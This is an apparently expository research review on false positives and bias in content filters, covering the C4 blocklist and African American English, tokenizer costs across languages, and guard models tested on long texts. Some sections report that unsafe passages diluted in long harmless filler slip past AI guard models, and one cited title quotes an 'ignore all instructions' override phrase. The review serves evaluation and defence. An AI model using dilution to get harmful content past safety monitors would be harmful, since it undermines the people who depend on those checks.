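Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced the dialect program in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They collected 59 million tweets sent by people in the United States in 2013 with a location attached, and used census data to find the racial and ethnic makeup of the few blocks around each location. They used this data to train the program to associate words with Black, White, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. The training treats a neighbourhood's makeup as a guide to the words people there use, but allows for differences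 between tweets, so a tweet in mainstream English from a mostly Black area can still be classified as White-aligned. For a new text, the program estimates what proportion of the words belongs to each group's vocabulary.

The program ignores word order, so it cannot detect AAE grammar directly. Blodgett and colleagues checked whether its scores still correlated with that grammar. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common among users with a strongly African American-aligned vocabulary as among White-aligned users. In individual tweets, however, this and two other AAE constructions were most frequent at scores of 0.7 to 0.8 and became rarer above that. The researchers suggest that length may be the reason, because the highest-scoring tweets averaged 7 tokens, compared with 9 overall.

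The problem is much worse on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAE speakers with some training in linguistics or computational linguistics to read about 1,000 C4 texts that the program had classified as AAE. The higher the program's score, the less often the speakers found any features of AAE.

| Program's score for AAE | Number of C4 pages | Share in which native speakers found AAE features |
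|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Many of the pages without AAE features were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. These lists probably score higher for AAE than ordinary prose because they contain few of the words that every group uses. Some pages were in other varieties of English, including Hawaiian Creole. Of the C4 texts in which readers did find AAE features, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating AAE in their advertising.

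The 23% figure covers only 120 pages, so it is weak evidence on its own about the 42% removal rate. Weighted by the number of pages, native speakers found AAE features in about four in ten of the pages scoring above 0.5. They did not check pages with lower scores, which made up roughly four fifths of the AAE pages in C4. Dodge and colleagues classified each page by the highest of its four scores, so a page could count as AAE with a score only just above 0.25.

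The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods, and the rate for real AAE could be very different. For example, if 40% of the labelled pages contain real AAE, the filter could have removed 60% of those and 30% of the mislabelled pages, or 15% and 60%, and the overall rate would be 42% in both cases.

Some evidence supports the first of these. The native speakers found AAE in a larger share of the removed pages than of the remaining ones, which implies that the filter removed real AAE at a higher rate than mislabelled pages. Deas and colleagues also used a second program, which checks for 17 grammatical features of AAE, and found that the blocklist made all 17 less frequent in the labelled pages. Dropping "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less common afterwards.

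This supports the claim that the blocklist removed a large share of AAE pages, but not the exact figure. The check also leaves out AAE pages that the program mistook for White-aligned English. Those pages probably contain fewer distinctive words and may have passed the blocklist more often.

We can be even less confident in the 32% for Hispanic-aligned English. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what their program had learned about Hispanic and Asian vocabulary (it put Spanish words in the Asian category, for example), and they left both categories out of their own comparisons. The program is more reliable on tweets, the kind of text it was trained on, and researchers have used it to look for bias in tweet classifiers.

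### AAE in other corpora and filters

Deas and colleagues examined 12 training corpora. The share of texts classed as AAE was highest in RedPajama-v2, at 0.18%. It was 0.007% in the original RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

They also tested 16 automatic filters, most of them trained classifiers that judge whether a text is English or of good quality. They compared equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 texts with an AAE score of at least 0.8 and texts with a White-aligned score of at least 0.8. Of the 16 filters, 13 rated the AAE texts as less worth keeping on average. These included the only toxicity filter, which was used for the Dolma corpus and trained on Jigsaw's toxic-comment data.

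These are differences in average scores, so they don't measure how many harmless AAE texts the toxicity filter would remove at its usual threshold. The texts also come from the range of scores where native speakers found AAE features in fewer than a third of the C4 pages.

A second test used transcripts of conversations in AAE, along with tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven filters ranked the conversations above both other sources, and 12 ranked tweets above lyrics. Genre evidently matters, but the test can't separate its effect from those of dialect and length, because it had no matching White-aligned texts and the lyrics were on average more than 20 times as long as the tweets.

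### What speakers lose

Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on the filtered text to work poorly on text from and about minorities, which would make tools such as translation and search less useful to those groups. This is an inference, because they didn't compare models trained with and without the blocklist. They did find one direct effect on T5, the language model that Raffel and colleagues trained on C4. T5's vocabulary of word fragments comes from the filtered pages, so it has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

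AAE would have been rare in C4 even without the blocklist. Deas and colleagues found that pages classed as AAE made up 0.11% of the corpus without it and 0.07% with it. Part of the shortage may come from an earlier step, which kept only pages that a language-identification program scored as at least 99% likely to be English. Blodgett and colleagues found that a similar program labelled 13.2% of African American-aligned tweets and 7.6% of White-aligned ones as not English. Nearly all the tweets it rejected were English. Nobody seems to have measured this error in C4, and the 42% would not include it, because both versions of the corpus had already gone through the language check.

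The filter could also affect toxic-comment classifiers, which developers often build by further training a pretrained language model on labelled comments. C4 contains no pages with a listed word, whether the use was abusive or friendly, so a model pretrained on it has to learn about that word from the labelled comments alone. If most of the labelled comments containing the word are abusive, people who use it in a friendly way may well get more false positives, as with "gay" in the Wikipedia data.

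None of these studies followed that chain from C4 to a finished classifier. The closest evidence is an experiment cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier, in which removing toxic text from the pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity. The experiment does not show whether the additional errors affected speakers of AAE more than others.

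## Safety classifiers tested on texts of up to 32,000 words

Guard models usually give a single verdict on a whole text, so length affects them differently from the C4 blocklist. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of guard models on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. As the texts got longer, most configurations flagged fewer of them, both harmful and harmless. Splitting the texts into chunks and flagging a text if any chunk was judged harmful restored detection, but false positives accumulated much as they do with a blocklist.

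Guard models mostly screen chatbot traffic, where "unsafe" covers dangerous instructions and self-harm as well as abuse. Few comments run to thousands of words, but detection drops at shorter lengths too. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of unsafe texts at 256 words and 38% at 1,024.

### One passage in a lot of harmless text

Chen and colleagues took passages labelled safe or unsafe from 17 existing test sets and placed each passage at one of five positions, from the start to the end, in filler from English Wikipedia. They had first run several guard models over the filler, in pieces of up to 2,048 characters, and removed any piece that at least one model flagged. Each finished text should therefore have the same label as the passage in it. The set had 12,800 safe texts and 17,600 unsafe ones.

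Between the shortest and the longest texts, the share of unsafe texts that the models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The share of safe texts recognised as safe changed little on average. Chen and colleagues report a fall of 1.3 points, but the results they list for the 15 configurations average to a rise of 1.3 points. In those results, the mean FPR fell from 13.3% to 12.0%, and the FPR fell in 11 configurations and rose in four.

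| Guard model | Unsafe texts caught, 256 words | Unsafe texts caught, 32,768 words | FPR, 256 words | FPR, 32,768 words | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% | 39.7% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78.1% | 16.9% | 13.7% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
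| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict setting | 87.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |

The two large increases in FPR come mostly from unreadable outputs. On very long texts, WildGuard and NemotronGuard V3 often gave neither a safe nor an unsafe verdict. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as wrong, so it was a false positive if the text was safe and a miss if it was unsafe. If unreadable outputs were equally common on both kinds of text, WildGuard labeled only about 3% of the longest safe texts unsafe, and NemotronGuard V3 about 10%. In practice, unreadable outputs on safe texts become false positives only if a site blocks anything without a clear verdict. A site that lets such texts through would miss the unsafe ones instead.

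A low FPR at this length is no sign of quality either. ShieldGemma reached 0% by calling every text safe.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports tests on short excerpts from the middle of contracts, starting at two tokens. The classifiers tested are designed to detect planted instructions rather than abuse. Most flagged almost nothing at any length, but some flagged nearly every excerpt once it reached 16 to 24 tokens, before a single sentence was complete. Another flagged short fragments, but its flag rate dropped by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens.

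### Dilution and the repeated-passage control

Adding filler makes the text longer and reduces the unsafe passage's share of it. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts by repeating the unsafe passage until it filled each one. These texts are as long as the ones with filler but contain no harmless material.

Average detection fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 when texts were lengthened with filler, but only from 85% to 68% when they were lengthened by repetition. Length alone lowered detection by about 18 points, compared with 51 for length and dilution together, so dilution probably explains most of the loss. The repetition control used only unsafe passages, so it can't measure how length alone affects false positives.

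The researchers also examined attention weights in six of the models. A guard model classifies its input at the last token, where it draws on the earlier tokens in proportion to attention weights that add up to 1. Every harmless token takes some of that weight. In the longest texts, the average weight on the unsafe passage was between a fifth and a third of its value in the shortest texts.

In a further test on texts of 8,192 words or more, the models caught 47.8% of the unsafe texts when nothing was masked and 70.2% when the filler was masked. When the unsafe passage was masked and an equal amount of filler was left visible, they still labeled the text "unsafe" 24% of the time. Those labels were either false alarms on harmless filler or responses to traces of the passage that the masking failed to remove.

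The models were also better at catching passages at the start or end of a user message than passages in between. The difference was about 7 points in messages of 256 words and 31 points in messages of 16,384 words.

Dilution can help people who write harmless texts, because a suspicious-looking phrase counts for less among plain ones. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect with documents that many chatbots retrieve and attach to a user's question for the model to draw on. The researchers attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 1,569 harmless questions of a kind that tends to cause false alarms. About 14% of the verdicts from five models changed. Roughly two thirds of the changes corrected a mistake, so false positives became rarer overall. When the researchers did the same with harmful questions, 11% of verdicts changed, and 72% of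 those changes were new mistakes.

Length was probably not the main cause, because one document changed many verdicts and further documents changed few others. Llama Guard 4 was a partial exception. On harmful questions, the share of its changed verdicts that were mistakes rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten. She and colleagues suggest that guard models may associate informational prose with safe content. If so, the benefit depends on the style of the surrounding text and may not extend to a long, friendly post in AAE.

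### Chunking and its false-positive cost

To counter dilution, Chen and colleagues split each text into chunks with the same number of words, ran the guard model on each chunk, and flagged the text if the model flagged any chunk. A 30-word threat takes up nearly half of a 64-word chunk, however long the original text was.

The full system first runs the model on the whole text and accepts the verdict if it is "unsafe". Otherwise, it chooses a chunk size, or no chunking, based on the text's length and whether a user or a chatbot wrote it. For six models, this raised the average F1 score from 64.9 to 82.0. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe texts caught, and 100 is perfect.) But the mean false positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. On a site with 100,000 texts, 5% of them unsafe, the system would wrongly flag about 28,000 safe texts instead of 16,000.

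After chunking, the share of flags that were correct fell only slightly, from 82.4% to 80.3%, on a test set in which 58% of the texts were unsafe. If only 5% were unsafe, roughly 85% of flags would be wrong before chunking and slightly more after it. The researchers also chose the chunk sizes that gave the best F1 on this test set, so a site with little unsafe text would have reason to choose larger chunks.

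With a fixed chunk size, the average FPR of the six models depended heavily on the number of chunks:

| Length of text | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 words | 30.8% | 24.9% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 16,384 words | 64.2% | 48.9% | 39.1% | 29.7% |
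| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

Wrong flags accumulate as texts get longer, but more slowly than the simple formula for the blocklist would suggest. A text of 32,768 words has 128 chunks of 256 words. If each chunk had an independent 14.2% chance of a wrong flag, practically every text would get one. Only 45.4% did, because nearly all the chunks were filler that guard models had already approved. If the errors were independent, a wrong flag on 0.36% of the filler chunks would be enough to explain the rise from 14.2% to 45.4%.

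Nobody screens ordinary text in this way, so classifiers may well wrongly flag it more often. If models wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary 256-word chunks, about 92% of harmless 32,000-word texts would get at least one flag. Chen and colleagues repeated some tests with real conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia as filler, and detection fell by 33 to 41 points, but they give no false-positive rates for these fillers. The starting false-positive rate of 14.2% is probably higher than a site would see, since some of the safe passages came from test sets of innocent questions that sound dangerous.

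On two sets of chatbot answers lengthened with filler, chunking raised the FPR from 26.3% to 31.5% in one and lowered it from 24.9% to 23.7% in the other. The fall is unexpected because the system keeps every "unsafe" verdict from its first pass, so chunking should only add flags. It probably happened because some outputs were unreadable for the whole text, and so counted as errors, but became readable for short chunks.

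Chen and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the text whole. It strengthens the parts of the model that already put the most weight on unsafe passages. F1 and the FPR both rose less, to 76.4 and 21.9%. On both sets of chatbot answers, it lowered the FPR, to 20.4% and 15.8%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a site that rents a moderation service usually doesn't have.

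A site that wants to keep chunking can raise the threshold for each chunk. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which concerns a detector of planted instructions, gives the rate that each of N chunks must meet to keep the FPR for the whole text at a target α:

FPR per chunk = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For a 128-chunk text to have an FPR of 5%, each chunk's FPR must be about 0.04%. The stricter threshold this requires will miss more abuse. Without such an adjustment, that detector's FPR rose with length even though its AUC stayed above 0.99.

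Researchers also use the any-chunk rule to measure toxicity. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), a peer reviewer's comment counts as toxic if a classifier flags any window of 510 tokens. Neighbouring windows overlap by about half, so a comment of 2,000 tokens has seven windows instead of the four it would have without overlap. A comparison between groups of reviews could therefore partly reflect differences in their length.

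### Averaging the evidence

A classifier can also score each word or chunk and take the average. False positives then usually become rarer as texts get longer, because unusual scores cancel out. Suppose the scores of harmless words follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and are independent of one another. For a text of n words and a threshold t:

FPR = 1 − Φ((t − m) × √n / s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, the FPR is 6.7% at 4 words and 0.1% at 16.

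The result changes if harmless words in some dialect score higher on average. The table varies only this mean, with the same threshold and standard deviation throughout.

| Length | Mean score 0.2 | Mean score 0.3 | Mean score 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 6.7% | 15.9% | 59.9% |
| 16 words | 0.1% | 2.3% | 69.1% |
| 64 words | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 84.1% |

Averaging word scores removes the effect of a moderate bias against a dialect as texts get longer, but it makes the effect of a severe bias worse. If the mean score for harmless words in the dialect is above the threshold, the classifier flags harmless texts more consistently as they get longer.

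Averaging also makes a short abusive passage in a long text harder to detect. If 20 words of a 1,000-word text score 0.9 and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.214, far below the threshold.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) derives a formula of this kind for programs that detect AI-written text, and tests three of them on human writing. When the threshold for one detector, Binoculars, was set to give an FPR of 5% at 200 tokens, the FPR at 10 tokens was 29.4%. For a second detector, which averages how predictable each token is, the FPR fell to 1.0%, because the average score of human text changed with length. So even when a classifier uses averaging, it has to be tested to find out whether its FPR rises or falls on short texts.

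Their remedy is a separate threshold for each range of lengths, which kept the average FPR at about 5% from 10 to 200 tokens. The FPR still differed between kinds of writing. At 50 tokens, the second detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages at the same threshold. Janga and Zhan conclude that a group such as non-native writers needs its own calibration and test, and the same presumably applies to speakers of a dialect.

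*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) compares Perspective's toxicity scores for whole documents with averages over chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 characters. If Perspective's limit of 501 characters already applied then, the scores reflected only the opening of each document or chunk.

### Length-matched examples and the top two windows

kNNGuard is a guard that needs no training. It compares a new text with 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable examples and lets the 13 most similar ones vote, giving closer examples more weight. It measures similarity in two ways. One uses the internal state of a language model after the last token of the text, and the other uses a small separate program, an encoder, that turns the text into a list of numbers.

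*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested kNNGuard on texts of different lengths. When the classifier used only the language model's internal state, its AUC for harmful content was 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The reference examples were all short, and a language model's internal state shifts as a text gets longer, so long texts matched the examples poorly whatever they were about.

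Giving kNNGuard a separate set of 100 long examples for long texts raised the AUC to 0.722. This resembles Dixon and colleagues' balancing by length. A single set of 100 mixed short and long examples helped less and made kNNGuard worse on short texts.

Ronchetti then took a score at every 256th token and averaged the two highest. This gave an AUC of 0.828, compared with 0.815 for the single highest score. The difference is too small to show which method is better, but the reasoning for averaging is sound. Suppose one window of a harmless text scores 0.7 and the others score 0.1. The highest score exceeds a threshold of 0.5, but the average of the top two is 0.4, so the text isn't flagged. An abusive remark confined to one window could also go unflagged. The audit reports only AUC, so the effect on false positives at a real threshold is unknown.

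The encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each text and still reached an AUC of 0.785 on the long texts. In this test set the harmful subject tended to run through the whole text, so the opening was about as informative as the middle or the end. The same limit would reduce accuracy much more on long, polite comments that end in an insult.

### Words cut in half

Cutting a text short can itself cause a false positive. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues noticed this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), when they measured the toxicity of text written by language models. Earlier researchers had stopped each sample after 20 tokens, which can cut off the last word and leave a fragment such as "ass" that toxicity classifiers may react to. Welbl and colleagues used longer samples and removed unfinished sentences. They also found that classifiers tended to agree better with human raters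 on longer samples.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a toxicity test in several languages, still split web documents in half by character count, because languages such as Japanese don't put spaces between words. The researchers accepted that this would leave some words incomplete.

Chen and colleagues avoided splitting words by measuring chunks in words. When windows are measured in tokens, the risk depends on the language. At 1.3 tokens per word, about 23% of cuts fall inside a word, while at 4 tokens per word, 75% do. These figures don't measure how often the resulting fragments look abusive, which surely varies. The overlapping windows Ronchetti used for the encoder keep a sentence whole in at least one window if it is short enough, but they can still leave a fragment at the edge of another.

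### The same text in more tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks strings that were rare in its training text into many pieces. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared translations of the same text and found that some had up to 15 times as many tokens as others.

*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's tokenizer at the time needed up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for languages in the Latin script. Unequal training data only partly explained the gap, because the counts still differed when the researchers trained new tokenizers on the same content in each language. Because of the higher counts, ChatGPT's limit of 4,096 tokens left no room for even one worked example for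 most of the Telugu and Amharic test items.

Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap with English for some languages, but others still need many more tokens. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, 5.01 times as many for Odia and 13.72 times as many for Santali in its own script. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) tested GPT-5's tokenizer on 20 African languages and found a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word as in English, with 7.4 times as many for Amharic and 8.9 times as many for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Because they are per word, Somide's figures overstate the difference for languages that use one word where English uses several.

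The gap also depends on the tokenizer. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case in Shan, a language of Myanmar, which takes 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but less than half as many with that of multilingual BERT. A low count isn't necessarily better, since a tokenizer can produce one by replacing each word it doesn't recognise with a single "unknown" token. A guard model normally keeps the tokenizer of the language model it was built from, which for Llama Guard 3 is Llama 3.1. The figures for GPT models are therefore only a rough guide to how large the problem could be.

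When a classifier works in windows, more tokens mean more windows. At 1.3 tokens a word, a harmless text of 390 words has 507 tokens and fits in one window of 512 tokens. At 4 tokens a word, it has 1,560 tokens and needs four windows. If the FPR is 2% per window and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong flag rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. This assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on each window, so any extra errors that a guard model makes in a language it handles poorly would add to the effect.

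The fourth and last window in this example holds only 24 tokens, about six words. If the classifier often makes mistakes on short fragments, this window could be the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Merging it with the third, if the model's input limit allows, would lower the chance of a wrong flag to 5.9%.

The effect depends on the any-window rule. If the classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, it covers the whole text at 1.3 tokens a word but only the first 128 words at 4 tokens a word. The second writer then has no extra risk of a false positive, but people who receive abuse in that language get less protection. Averaging across windows would not multiply the chances of a false positive either. Measuring windows in words would remove most of the difference between languages that put spaces between words, if each window still fits the model's token limit. Setting the threshold by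 the number of windows, using the formula from *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, would also help.

No published study appears to have measured this effect in moderation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) comes closest, reporting almost no correlation (0.011) between the number of tokens a prompt needed relative to English and differences in safety between languages. It tested how safely language models respond to harmful prompts, so it provides little evidence about harmless posts that a classifier splits into windows. It would be fairly simple to test the effect directly by running a windowed classifier on the same harmless texts in many languages, once with windows measured in tokens and once in words, and comparing the false-positive rates.

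## African American English in Twitter hate-speech datasets

Classifiers flag harmless African American English (AAE) more often than other harmless text, even when every text is short. Most of the evidence comes from Twitter, which limited posts to 140 characters until November 2017 and 280 after that. A classifier normally reads a whole tweet and gives it one score, so errors can't accumulate across chunks, and there is little harmless text to dilute the effect of any one word. Tweets with the most strongly AAE-aligned vocabulary are also slightly shorter than average, so a tendency to flag longer texts would, if anything, cause fewer of them to be flagged.

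### The two audits of 2019

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, contains 24,783 tweets that crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, contains about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that Blodgett and colleagues had built from census data. The more a tweet's words resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.36).

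They then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets held back from training. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the network trained on the Davidson dataset classified 46.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. For the "abusive" label in the Founta dataset, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. Among tweets that raters had labelled offensive or hateful, the Davidson network missed 7.9% of the White-aligned tweets and 1.1% of the AAE ones.

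The best-known result, that AAE tweets were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive, comes from a further test on everyday tweets. On average, the Davidson network gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, and White-aligned tweets 18.5%. Sap and colleagues also tested tweets by people who had stated their own race, which avoids relying on a dialect program. The averages there were closer, at 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors, as one would expect, since many African Americans write most of their tweets in other varieties of English.

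Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simpler kind of classifier, which weighs single words and runs of up to three words. They trained it on five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used, and ran each version on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE-aligned or mostly in White-aligned language. These are the main results:

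| Training dataset | Label | AAE-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
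| Founta, 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta, 2018 | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The one reversal, for racism in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, means little because the rates are very low and a single user wrote 99% of the dataset's racist examples, most of which are anti-Muslim.

### How the bias gets into a classifier

Abuse is rare in ordinary tweets, so researchers building a dataset usually search for it. The Davidson dataset consists of tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. Some of those terms have friendly uses in AAE. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues used for their audit, the form of the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of the 1.1 million AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the 14.5 million White-aligned ones. AAE-aligned tweets therefore made up 7% of the collection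 but about 53% of the tweets containing that word. Searching for it produces a sample with a much higher proportion of AAE than a random sample would have.

Crowd workers then label the tweets, usually without knowing who wrote them or to whom. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", because "his ass" can act much like a pronoun. A rater who doesn't know the construction may take it as an insult. Perspective, which was trained on crowd workers' labels, gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other 6%. Some raters may also have had trouble with English. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and that its builders did not consider whether this affected the labels.

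After these two steps, the Davidson dataset had very few AAE tweets labelled harmless, as the results from Sap and colleagues show. Their network classified 94.3% of the AAE test tweets correctly, so it misclassified 5.7%. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not labelled offensive. Those tweets therefore made up at most 0.057 / 0.463, or about 12%, of the AAE test tweets, which means raters had labelled at least about 88% offensive.

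If most of the AAE tweets in a classifier's training data are labelled offensive, the classifier can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offence, as the Wikipedia classifier did with the word "gay". Sap and colleagues trained a simple model that gives each word a weight. In the Founta dataset, the words that counted most towards "hateful" were two forms of the n-word ending in "-a". In the Davidson dataset, "yankees", "bird" and "charlie" counted against hate speech. Hatebase lists all three, but people mostly use them innocently. The searches presumably brought in many tweets about baseball, which the raters recognised as harmless. If the raters had also recognised friendly AAE as harmless, a model could have learned to do the same.

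Overall accuracy is not a measure of false positives. The Davidson network was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%) because it classified nearly every AAE tweet as offensive, which usually matched the labels.

As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, African American English is a variety of English, the language with the most training data, so a shortage of data can't be the only cause of its false positives. More data of the same kind would not help much.

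### What raters know and believe

Sap and colleagues collected new ratings for 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets to find out whether raters would label AAE differently if they knew more about the writer. Some raters saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and some saw the writer's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

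| What raters saw | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and writer's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% could be due to chance, but the other three drops are too large for that. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which also told these workers that African Americans consider the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" harmless. Some workers may have followed that hint or tried not to seem prejudiced. The experiment shows that context changes the labels, but not how accurate the new labels were, because it had no labels from AAE speakers to compare them with and about three quarters of the workers were White.

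Raters' beliefs also matter, but less than people often suggest. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE without swear words. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so their scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Scores on the same scale accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts, which higher scorers rated as less racist.

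In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained swear words or slurs. Conservative raters found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The difference in racism ratings was larger for posts containing the n-word ending in "-a".

Sap and colleagues had expected White raters to find AAE more offensive than Black raters did, but the first study found no clear difference. Recruiting more Black raters may therefore not be enough, though AAE speakers might have answered differently, since not every Black rater speaks AAE. Choosing raters for their politics doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the 2016 Waseem dataset, and the classifier trained on it still flagged AAE-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as White-aligned ones.

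### Swear words or grammar

AAE differs from other varieties of English in vocabulary and grammar, and a classifier could react to either. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) trained two classifiers, one on the Davidson dataset and one on part of the Founta dataset, and ran them on 50,000 AAE tweets. In about 6,000 tweets, a program replaced the swear words with milder ones of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

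| Training dataset | Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta | Hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words account for many of the flags, but not all of them. After the replacement, the Davidson classifier still labeled 64% of these tweets offensive, compared with 28% of the full collection. Some of the remaining flags come from imperfect editing, since only 78% of the 50 edited tweets the researchers checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some of the tweets may also have been hostile regardless of their wording.

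Harris and colleagues looked for four groups of AAE grammatical constructions, including "he be", "they done" and "ain't nobody". The Davidson classifier called between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each group offensive, about the same as for the whole collection. The researchers concluded that these constructions have little effect, but that goes too far because the whole collection was already in AAE. The classifier was no more likely to flag an AAE tweet with habitual "be" than other AAE tweets. Testing whether the grammar itself raises the score would require comparing the same sentence with and without it, which Harris and colleagues suggest for future work.

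Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled more than 99% of tweets with the n-word ending in "-a" as hate speech or offensive in both groups. AAE-aligned writers who used the word were therefore hardly more likely to be flagged for it, but they used it 15 times as often. The results for "bitch" were similar.

That classifier flagged 22.2% of all AAE-aligned tweets and 8.4% of White-aligned ones, a gap of about 14 percentage points. Given how often each group used these two words, they can account for only about 3 of those points. The rest must come from other features of the tweets, such as other swear words, harmless AAE vocabulary or grammar.

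Classifiers may handle ordinary swearing better than words that have a friendly meaning within one community. Sabadin and colleagues cite results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. Four classifiers handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea," almost perfectly, but they correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves.

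### Does a higher flag rate mean more false positives?

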